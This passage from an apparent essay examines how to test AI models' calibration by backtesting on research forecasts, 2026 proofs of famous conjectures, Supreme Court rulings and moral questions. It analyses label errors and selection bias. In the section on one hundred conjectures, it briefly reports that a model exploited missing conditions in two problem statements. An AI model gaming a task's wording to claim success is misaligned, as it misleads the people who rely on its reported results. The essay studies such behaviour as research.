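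The questions seem partly to blame, because of how the "no" questions were made. GPT-4o produced them by altering true claims, often by adding a condition. For instance, a paper in Science reported that in certain catalysts the interactions between metal atoms matter more than the effect of the oxide underneath. The altered question was whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 searched the web, found the paper and answered yes. The label was no, because the abstract doesn't mention 2 nanometres. But that omission doesn't show that nobody had established the narrower claim, so the label is a poor proxy for the truth.

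With unrestricted web search, which let it look up the papers, GPT-5.4 got 95.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions right in a sample of 500 events, but only 59.9 percent of the yes-or-no questions. Searching also made it more overconfident about the altered claims. For events after its cutoff, its average confidence on those questions exceeded its accuracy by 21 points without search and 51 points with it. It seems to have found the original result and missed the alteration.

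One of the four models tested with unrestricted search scored 77.9 percent, so the questions are answerable. When people and GPT-4o had the same background documents for yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI research, people got 73.0 percent right and GPT-4o got 52.5 percent. However, many of the events had already happened when people answered, and the researchers could only ask them to skip any they recognised. The people were therefore simulating ignorance, which may have inflated their scores.

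The late dates are also hard to interpret because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026 and leaves out those that took longer. Suppose 100 possible advances are each equally likely to come in any year from 2026 to 2030. A sensible forecaster would predict the middle of 2028 for each. By the end of 2026, about 20 will have happened, and a tester who scores only those will find the forecasts two years late on average, even though no one could have made better ones. The models may in fact expect progress too late, but almost any forecaster would appear to do so when tested only on completed advances.

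The calibration results are more useful. On the choice of mechanism, expected calibration error was 0.033 for GPT-5.4, 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at least 0.2 for the other four models. On the yes-or-no questions, all six models had errors between 0.16 and 0.31. Doubtful labels probably account for some of that error. Still, the two best models were well calibrated on the mechanism questions and badly calibrated on the yes-or-no questions, even though both kinds came from the same papers.

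### Other forecasts of research

CUSP's figures are already dated. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is much stronger than GPT-5.4 and might read the altered claims more carefully. Other recent studies test different skills and don't settle whether newer models are better calibrated.

Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) tests how well a model can write the title and abstract of a future AI paper, given the team behind it and the earlier work it builds on. A language model rates how closely the result matches the real paper, and GPT-5 averaged about 5.6 out of 10. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) checks lists of predicted research ideas against later papers. Qwen2.5 had more matches than other models, but its predictions were also broader and so easier to match, as with the broad questions in Mao's astronomy study. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can find an idea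 that researchers go on to pursue, not how confident the model is that the idea is right.

Models seem to do better when they only have to compare two options. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas in language processing would do better on a benchmark, and these models matched or outperformed frontier models. Comparing ideas doesn't require giving a probability of success, so a model can be good at it and still be badly calibrated.

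### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's probabilities were inaccurate but useful for ranking questions, in this case mathematical conjectures. The study tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. In August 2026, the researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures, half little known and half moderately well known, that it had at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability of success for each, and over the next three weeks it tried to solve them all, with access to the web and to software for calculations.

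The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the model stated its probabilities, including five that it had wrongly listed as open. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. In the other two, the model had exploited missing conditions in the problem statement. Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved nine, or 10.3 percent. It had given the 87 an average probability of 61.7 percent, which implied that it would solve about 54.

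| Stated probability of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and always said 10.3 percent would have scored 0.093.

The probabilities still contained information about which problems the model would solve. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs, and the model ranked the success higher in about 501 of them, for an AUROC of 0.714. The AUROC depends only on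 the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if every probability were divided by six. The order is useful to a mathematician with limited time, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75 percent, but only 5 of the other 70.

That ranking rests on only nine solutions, and they were not all independent. One argument solved two related problems and another solved three, so there were at most six separate successes. With so few, the AUROC could easily have been quite a bit higher or lower.

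Asking the model for 100 problems with at least a 50 percent chance of success may also have raised its stated probabilities. The model might not have known of 100 such problems, and might have filled the list by rating doubtful ones just above the limit. Nearly half of the 87 problems fell in the lowest permitted band. Selecting problems by stated probability would not by itself make a calibrated model look overconfident, because it would still succeed on about 60 percent of the problems it rated at 60 percent. A better design would have people choose the problems and let the model give any probability from 0 to 1.

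Khaitan and colleagues report another cause: the model often mistook a promising simplification for a nearly finished proof. The problem it rated at 90 percent reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

The study measures whether a model can predict its own success, not how confident it is that the conjectures are true. These differ because a model may be right that a conjecture is true but wrong that it can prove it. To measure confidence in the conjectures, the researchers would have had to ask the model for a separate credence in each one and score it once somebody had found a proof or a counterexample.

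### The problems settled in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest test because a proof settles a question regardless of what mathematicians believed beforehand. Computers can also check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean.

Three famous problems were solved within three months in 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can if an outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI's results were fully written out in Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge announced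 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Maintainers of Lean and its main library certified it as correct in a joint statement published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had checked the proof, and two others had confirmed that it proves exactly the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet paid its million-dollar Millennium prize for the problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute's rules also require that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A tester doesn't need to wait for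 that, because the label depends only on whether the hypothesis is true.

As of December 2024, 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92 percent chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if it was proved or disproved by 2100. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.006 if the hypothesis is proved true.

Forecasts of the date did much worse. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave AI a 38 percent chance in November 2025. On a related question, the median date that 21 forecasters gave for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. On *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a small play-money market, traders put the chance of no proof at 86 percent in October 2025. That market requires publication in a leading journal, so the proof may not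 count for some time. If it does count, the implied forecast of 14 percent will score 0.74. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

Forecasters were sometimes more accurate. On the Metaculus question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance in January 2025. They were apparently better at predicting that one of several problems would be solved than which one or when.

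A model's ability to solve a problem may change within months. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. A credence of 0.05 that Claude could prove it would have seemed sensible that month. The truth of the hypothesis and most of the published evidence for it did not change between August and November.

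Expert opinion is harder to score because it often comes without numbers. The number theorist Peter Sarnak gave a talk on the hypothesis in April 2026. *Sarnak's talk of April 15, 2026* (Knill, 2026) describes him as optimistic, but a tester can't calculate a Brier score from that description.

### Asking archived models

If nobody recorded credences before the proofs, a tester can still obtain them by asking models trained before then. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was in use in August 2026, before any of the three announcements. Unlike talkie, it can follow research mathematics, so the tester doesn't have to give up mathematical ability to get a model that hasn't seen the proofs.

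The tester would switch off web access, take the wording of each conjecture from a paper that posed it, and ask the model for its credence in the conjecture and, separately, in its denial. The model should give separate answers about whether the claim is true, whether anyone will settle it by a given date, and whether the model itself can settle it. Companies sometimes withdraw or update the models they run, so it is safer to use models whose weights anyone can download and keep.

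The three famous problems would be poor test items on their own. The Riemann hypothesis was open, but it was hardly contested if forecasters gave it 92 percent. Most specialists also expected VP ≠ VNP to be true. A model that repeated the majority view would score well on both without weighing any evidence. Conjectures that divided mathematicians, or that most of them believed but turned out to be false, would be more informative.

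Recently settled problems may now supply enough test items. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving an open problem. If each gave one independent yes-or-no item, an expected score of 80 percent would typically vary by only 1.5 percentage points by chance. Another possible source is *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can prove or disprove conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each solution therefore also shows whether the conjecture was true. Some of the conjectures are probably mistranslated into formal language, and those are likely to be easier to settle, so a tester would have to check the wording of each solved item.

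Testing only on problems that AI has solved could badly distort the results, because they are not a random sample of open problems. Suppose 800 of 1,000 open conjectures are true, and an AI system can prove 10 percent of the true ones and find counterexamples to 40 percent of the false ones. It will settle 80 true conjectures and 80 false ones. A model that gave every conjecture a 0.8 probability of being true would be perfectly calibrated on all 1,000, but would look overconfident by 30 percentage points on the 160 settled ones, since only half of those are true. If counterexamples were harder to find than proofs, the model would look underconfident instead.

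Testers could avoid this by first listing open conjectures, recording credences for all of them, and reporting how many have been settled along with the scores. The unsettled ones still couldn't be scored, but readers could see how selective the scored group was. Mathematicians and AI systems are now settling problems so quickly that such a list might yield useful results within a year.

### Rediscovery

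Another kind of test checks whether an AI system could have made a famous discovery. In the proposed Einstein Test, a committee secretly chooses a past breakthrough, such as special relativity, and gives the system everything known before that discovery. The system also gets guidance on the problems scientists faced at the time, such as the puzzling behaviour of light, and can ask for the results of experiments that were possible then. It passes if it produces a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

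Michael Hla has tried something like this on a small scale with GPT-1900, a vintage model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The version in Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.29 billion parameters. According to its description, the standard base model had included some later text, so Hla also built a version without it. Hla trained another version, in Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, by reinforcement learning to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics could not, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

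Giving the model these observations helps it a great deal. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which would overturn their theories. Choosing the photoelectric effect relies on hindsight, and the training teaches the model that the old theory fails. The Einstein Test acknowledges this risk and calls for guidance written carefully to avoid it.

Even a flawless rediscovery would be little evidence about calibration, because a test that checks only for the right theory ignores the wrong ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 theories, gives each a credence of 0.9, and one of them is special relativity. It has made the discovery, but the other 99 theories are false and its Brier score is about 0.80.

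Rediscovery tests also use only disputes that the new idea won. *The Coherence Principle* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026) estimates that theories that broke an accepted rule won roughly 20 to 40 percent of past disputes in modern particle physics and cosmology. If the true figure is 30 percent, a system that always backs the rule-breaking theory would pass every rediscovery test but be wrong in 70 percent of real disputes.

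A test of calibration would have to include the failures too, in their historical proportion. In the nineteenth century, astronomers attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they expected, Vulcan, didn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. A tester could give a vintage model both sets of observations and ask how likely it is that each irregularity comes from an unseen planet. A well-calibrated model might give Vulcan a fairly high probability, because the same reasoning had worked for Neptune. That answer would lower its score, even though it was reasonable at the time.

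## Legal questions, where a court's ruling creates the answer

A court settles a legal question by authority, and there may be no independent fact behind the answer. When a country's highest court rules that a certain kind of police search is unlawful, lower courts have to treat it as unlawful, even if most lawyers think the judges made a mistake. By contrast, the planet Vulcan never existed, whatever astronomers thought in 1900.

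A model whose answer matches the ruling may have predicted what the court would do, or it may have found the correct law. These two tasks can lead to different answers. In 1895, for example, there could have been equally good reasons to conclude that the US Constitution forbade racial segregation and to predict that the Supreme Court would allow it.

Using court rulings to score a model's answers about what the law is can make a well-calibrated model look bad, just as wrong labels can in science. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in its answers to yes-or-no questions about the law and is right that often, while the court gets the law right 70 percent of the time, independently of the model. The rulings will match only 62 percent of the model's answers, so the model will look overconfident by 18 percentage points.

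### Holmes, Hart and Dworkin

Legal philosophers disagree about whether there is any correct law apart from what courts do. In his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes looks at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about staying out of trouble. This man has no interest in legal principles and just wants to know how the courts are likely to act. Holmes concludes that the law is only "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact."

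This theory makes scoring easy. Each question needs a named court and a date, and the outcome is 1 if that court rules the way the question describes. If the court overrules itself fifty years later, the tester adds a new question and keeps the old label. But the theory doesn't fit every legal question. A judge who wonders what the Constitution requires isn't trying to forecast their own vote, and a user who asks how a court *should* rule on a new kind of case wants more than a forecast.

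The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by comparing law to games. A scorer's decision is final but not infallible, because the scorer is applying a rule and can apply it wrongly, for example by failing to see that a ball crossed the line. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer could never be wrong, and the players could only try to predict the score.

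Hart thought that judges sometimes have discretion. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) explains his view that legal rules have an "open texture" that leaves some cases unregulated, and that judges make new law when they decide those cases. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may not settle whether a child's electric toy car is allowed.

On Hart's view, a tester can score a model's answer about the ordinary car against the rule itself, and a court's ruling is strong but fallible evidence of what the rule requires. The question about the toy car had no answer until a court gave one. Before the ruling, "the law doesn't settle this" would have been the right answer, but a yes-or-no test doesn't allow it. This is a serious problem for tests based on Supreme Court cases, because the Court mostly takes hard ones. If Hart is right, many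 of those cases can only be used to test how well a model forecasts rulings.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have right answers, and that law contains principles as well as rules. In 1889 a New York court considered whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court applied the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong and ruled that he could not inherit. Dworkin thought that judges should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, and that one side nearly always has a right to win.

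One of Dworkin's examples shows what is at stake for scoring. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, but some choices are wrong. If the lieutenant says to take any five men, no choice is wrong, and an observer can only guess whom the sergeant will pick. Dworkin accused Hart of treating judges in hard cases like the sergeant with a free choice. Shiner replies that Dworkin never shows this, because judges who make new law still have to take earlier decisions into account.

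| | What the label records | What a later overruling does | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | What the court did | Adds a new question | Scored as forecasts |
| Hart | What existing law required, if it settled the matter | May correct a mistake or change the law | No answer before the ruling |
| Dworkin | The best reading of the law | Gives evidence that the earlier ruling was wrong | Have an answer, which the court may miss |

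If Dworkin is right, a ruling is a proxy ground truth much like a scientific consensus, and the earlier formula for wrong labels applies. But it is hard to estimate how many labels are wrong, because lawyers who disagree about a case also disagree about whether the court got it wrong, often because they have different views of how judges should read the law. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three people with legal training classify 220 Supreme Court opinions on fourteen such matters, including whether the opinion's author followed the text of a law or its purpose, and whether constitutional meanings are fixed or evolve. On average, two of them gave the same label 69 percent of the time. A tester who wants labels for the correct law would first have to choose a theory of interpretation, and a model that is well calibrated under one theory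 could be badly calibrated under another.

### Rulings that the Court later rejected

The Supreme Court has sometimes given opposite answers to the same question. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), it upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and within a few years it applied the ruling to public transport.

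In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court let Georgia criminalise gay sex, even in private between consenting adults. *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) overruled *Bowers*. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The Court partly reaffirmed that right in 1992 and abolished it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

A tester who uses the Court's latest ruling as the label therefore gets different answers in different years.

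| Question | Label in 1950 | 1990 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the guarantee of equal protection forbid segregated trains? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Constitution protect private gay sex between adults? | No ruling yet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Constitution protect a right to abortion? | No ruling yet | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a model gives each question a credence of 0.7 for "yes". Its average Brier score is 0.22 with the labels of 1990, 0.09 with those of 2010, and 0.22 again with those of 2026, although its answers stay the same. Under Holmes's theory the score can't shift this way, because the tester would ask what the Court will rule in a particular year. A model's prediction in 1985 that the Court would uphold Georgia's law is still correct after *Lawrence*.

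A court's reasons for overruling a precedent also affect how a tester should grade earlier answers. In *Lawrence*, the majority said that *Bowers* had been wrong when the Court decided it, so a tester who accepts this should mark a "yes" from 1985 as correct. *Brown* is less clear. The Court relied on the importance of public education in 1954 and on recent psychological research, and it didn't say that *Plessy* had been wrong in 1896 until *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, nearly four decades after *Brown*.

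A tester also can't simply trust the later ruling over the earlier one. The majority in *Dobbs* said that *Roe* had been wrong from the start, and the three dissenting justices strongly disagreed. If the latest majority is always right about the past, then the law is whatever the current justices say it is, like the score in a game of scorer's discretion. Using only rulings that have stood for a long time doesn't help much either. A thirty-year minimum would have excluded *Bowers*, which lasted 17 years, but would eventually have included *Plessy*, which lasted 58, and *Roe*, which lasted 49.

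A ruling may also settle who decides a question without settling what the answer should be. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who opposes the power of judges to strike down legislation, describes *Dobbs* as a case in which the Court refused to exercise that power (*HLA Hart Memorial Lecture 2023*, Waldron 2023). *Dobbs* settled that legislatures may ban abortion, but not the moral question of whether they should.

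Models with different training cutoffs could show whether a credence is about the court or the law. Three new justices joined the Supreme Court between 2017 and 2020, which made it much more likely to overrule *Roe*. A tester could ask models with cutoffs in 2015 and 2021 whether the Court would overrule *Roe* by 2025, and separately whether the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The later model should be much more confident that the Court would overrule *Roe*, but its credence about the Constitution should be similar to the earlier model's, since the appointments were not arguments about what the Constitution means. If both credences changed sharply, the models would probably be forecasting the Court in both answers.

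### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Researchers have mostly tested forecasting, since predicting a ruling doesn't require a theory of what the correct law is. The side that asks the Supreme Court to hear a case usually wins, because the justices choose their cases and tend to take those they think a lower court got wrong. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts this side's historical success rate at 66 percent or more. A forecaster who knows nothing else can do fairly well by always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court.

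In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model predicted the justices' votes in the 2024 term from the lower court's decision, both sides' written arguments and the transcript of the hearing. A simulation turned the vote probabilities into a probability for each case.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
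|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| People on a prediction website | 76% | 81% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

The people had an advantage because they could read commentary and wait until just before each ruling to predict, but the model still did better at picking winners. In a similar contest over the 2002 term, a simple statistical model got 75 percent of cases right and legal experts got 59 percent.

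The model beat the base rate by only five cases. It got 46 of the 56 cases right, while the rule "always reverse" got 41. The model departed from the rule in only nine cases, predicting that the Court would uphold the lower court, and it was right in seven of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The model also missed eight of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court.

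Stiglitz also measured calibration, which earlier studies of the Court had not done. For individual votes, the expected calibration error was 0.058 and the Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares the Brier score with the 0.35 of a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. A forecaster who always gives a 65 percent chance of a vote to reverse is a harder baseline to beat, and would score $0.65 \times 0.35$, or about 0.23. For whole cases, the model scored 0.16, and always giving the base rate would score 0.20. The model's probabilities therefore contained some information about individual cases, but less than the comparison with 0.35 suggests. Stiglitz also used leading language models to extract the legal issues from the documents. If any of them had trained on text from after the rulings, hints about the outcomes could have reached the forecasting model.

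Counting votes can overstate the evidence, because the votes in a case are related. A model that misunderstands the case may get most of them wrong. Stiglitz's test covered 501 votes from one term. If the average correlation between a model's successes on the votes in a case were 0.5, nine votes would provide only as much evidence as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.5)$, or 1.8, independent ones, and the whole term would provide about as much as 100.

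Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four were released before the term began, so their original training data couldn't include the rulings. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices' votes came from assuming the Court's usual ideological divisions rather than from analyzing the case. The models predicted such divisions too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

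Vote accuracy could hide this mistake. The Court has six conservative and three liberal justices. Suppose a model predicts that the conservatives will outvote the liberals, and the Court then rules unanimously for the side the conservatives favoured. The model has picked the winner and got six of nine votes right, even though it badly misjudged how the justices would see the case.

Stiglitz's results also suggest that ideology makes forecasting easier. The model picked the winner in eight of the nine cases decided 6–3, many of which followed ideological lines, but in only six of the ten decided 7–2. For Holmes's bad man, a forecast based on the justices' politics is as good as any other. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the law requires, because a 6–3 case may be easy to predict even though a third of the justices think the majority got the law wrong.

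A single correct forecast proves little, as *Chatrie v. United States* shows. The case concerned police use of location records from mobile phones. After the hearing, the National Law Review published an experiment in which three legal AI products simulated the decision. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court's ruling against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. According to Feldman, the Associated Press thought the justices seemed inclined to allow this use of the records. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, which was the main point in dispute. The products seem to have read the case better than the reporters did, but a simple rule of always predicting reversal would have given the same forecast.

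Models do much better on cases that the Court has already decided, probably because they remember the results. Zheng and colleagues gave ten current models the facts and the main legal question from 110 decided cases. The models' answers matched the Court's 91 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always giving the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to recall. Good legal reasoning might explain part of it, but all 110 cases had a dissent, and no forecaster in the 2024 term came close to 91 percent.

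### Judgments written after the outcome

A model that has never seen a ruling may still be able to infer it from the test materials. Researchers often take the facts of a case from the published judgment, because the documents that the two sides filed beforehand are hard to get. The judge writes the judgment after reaching a decision, in order to justify it, so its account of the facts may hint at the outcome.

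In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They trained models on about 32,000 claims and tested them on another 1,128. The models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts taken from the judgment to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. The best model scored 0.62 on *macro-F1*, which averages performance over the three results and is 1 for perfect predictions. Legal experts with the same information scored about 0.51.

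The models' lead over the experts is partly due to hints in the text. Legal experts found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims, and all but one of the main trained models did better on those claims. Watson and colleagues then trained a model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". These were 4 percent of the phrases available to the full model, but the new model scored 0.56, still better than the experts.

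Removing the phrases before training lowered the full model's score only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that judgments contain useful information apart from such hints. However, deleting phrases can't undo a judge's choice of which facts to mention. Deciding which phrases to delete is also hard. A law professor and a doctoral student who checked a sample of 30 agreed on 73 percent.

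In some legal benchmarks, the text given to the model often states the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, tested models on court decisions from five European countries, using labels that the courts had attached to them. One task was to identify the type of a Dutch court document. A simple keyword search got 96 percent right, compared with 50 percent for always giving the most common label, because the document usually names its own type. When Ovcharov hid those words, one model's accuracy fell from 100 to 52 percent, although Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed.

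Predicting outcomes was much harder. For French cases, Ovcharov gave the models only the facts section, with the ruling removed. Seven of the nine models got between 30 and 41 percent right. Always naming the most common outcome would get 32 percent right.

Using documents from before the ruling, as Stiglitz did, is safer. Written arguments to the Court survive for many old cases, including *Brown*. But a current model would recognise *Brown* immediately, and instructions to ignore the outcome are unreliable.

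### Recognising overruled cases

To answer a legal question as of 1880, a model has to know which earlier decisions were still in force. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested part of this skill on 236 Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. They gave five models the full text of each decision and asked which case or cases it overruled, counting an answer as correct only if it named all of them. The two best models did worse on older decisions.

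| Date of the overruling decision | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

Old legal language may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest. The models may also have memorized the more recent overrulings, which lawyers and journalists discuss more often, rather than found them in the text. The earliest group has only 17 decisions, so the exact percentages mean little. Newer models may also do better.

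The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered "no" 55 times and "don't know" only three times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "don't know" 131 times. GPT-5's errors look like overconfidence, although the researchers didn't ask for probabilities.

In a backtest, a model that is mistaken about which precedents were in force could make a bad forecast even if it judged the rest of the case well. A tester could avoid this by listing the relevant precedents in the prompt. The list should come from lawyers' briefs of the time, because a list compiled today might favour the cases that later turned out to matter.

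## Moral questions, where agreement may not be evidence of truth

No court or experiment can settle whether slavery is wrong. Nearly everyone now agrees that it is, and a tester could use that agreement as the label when scoring a model limited to text available in 1750. The label would record what people came to believe. It is debatable whether moral beliefs become more accurate over time, or even whether moral facts exist.

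### Three possible targets

A backtest on a moral question could score three different things:

- **Later opinion:** what people came to believe.
- **Reflective opinion:** what people of the time would have believed if they had known more, reasoned better and listened to everyone affected.
- **Moral truth:** what is right.

In 1750 slavery was legal in all of Britain's American colonies except Georgia, which lifted its ban the next year. The Atlantic slave trade was growing. Some Quakers condemned slavery, but few other white writers did. The vintage models that Luo and colleagues compared have cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, so an example with a 1750 cutoff has to be hypothetical.

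Suppose model A finds the Quakers' arguments against slavery convincing but doubts that opinion will change, because the slave trade is profitable and growing. Model B accepts the usual defences of slavery but expects religious revivals and new kinds of work to turn people against it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that slavery is wrong | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Credence that most people in Britain will think so by 1850 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
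| Brier score on moral truth, if slavery is wrong | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| Brier score on later opinion | 0.81 | 0.04 |

In 1750, model A would have been the better source of moral advice, though model B would have been better for forecasts. A tester who uses modern opinion to label the correct answer to "Is slavery wrong?" is treating that opinion as a proxy for moral truth.

Reflective opinion is the hardest of the three to score, because the reflection mostly never took place. The nearest evidence comes from groups that did reflect, such as the Quakers in and around Philadelphia, who debated slavery for decades and in 1776 barred their members from owning slaves. This suggests that a person of 1750 could have reached the modern view by reflection. But the Quakers already believed that God speaks to everyone directly, and most of them rejected violence. A planter who started from different premises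 might have reflected just as long and produced a more elaborate defence of slavery.

### The circularity objection

The main objection to using later opinion as a label is that people call a moral change progress because they hold the later view. In full, the argument runs:

1. The tester marks a moral answer as right if it matches the view people hold today.
2. People who hold a view think it more accurate than the views it replaced.
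3. They would think so whether or not the change had brought them closer to the truth.
4. So the fact that a change looks like progress to them is not evidence that it was progress.
5. So a match with today's view is not evidence that a model's answer was accurate, unless there is some independent reason to trust today's view.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, calls the second premise nearly true by definition. A person who grew up in ancient Sparta or on a Virginia plantation and accepted the values there would think modern society had gone wrong.

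The premise holds for particular views, but people don't always favour their own time overall. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to rate, from 1 to 7, how much people today and people a century ago value being kind, honest and good. On average, they rated people of a century ago higher. About half of them then talked to talkie, the model of pre-1931 text, and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Their average rating for people of a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating for people today hardly changed. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5 instead, the rating for people of a century ago fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The participants seem to have thought well of people in the past until they saw those people's opinions on specific questions, and then marked them down by present standards, as the objection would lead one to expect.

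The objection depends mainly on its third premise, which is much weaker in science. Geologists who accepted continental drift also thought that they knew better than their predecessors, but whether the sea floor had magnetic stripes did not depend on what geologists believed. The objection succeeds in ethics if there is no comparable evidence there that is independent of people's beliefs.

Wilson's *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* gives related reasons to doubt that people now know that slavery is wrong. Ancient defenders of slavery included reflective philosophers with the same basic emotions as modern people, and moral opinion has often changed in ways nobody foresaw. Future generations may be appalled by today's prisons and arms trade. Wilson still concludes that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because otherwise humanity would have learned nothing about slavery since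 then, which seems plainly false. A sceptic would answer that this assumes the point in dispute.

Wilson also separates learning from cases where one society just does things differently. Some societies expect families to look after old people at home, and others rely on care homes. Both arrangements have advantages, and a switch from one to the other need not mean that anyone learned anything. A tester could use this distinction to exclude some questions, but deciding which changes count as learning takes moral judgement, so the tester's own views would still affect the score.

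### A random walk or a trend

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to look for independent evidence. Suppose a culture's values vary on 26 scales, each from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, as a great good, and another at −0.3, because it thinks people should favour their own race. On the *random walk* theory, these values drift without direction, and each generation approves of the values it happens to have. On the *arc of history* theory, they move slowly and unevenly towards the correct values.

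A simple formula shows the difference. If $v_t$ is a society's value on one scale at time $t$, and $v^*$ is the correct value,

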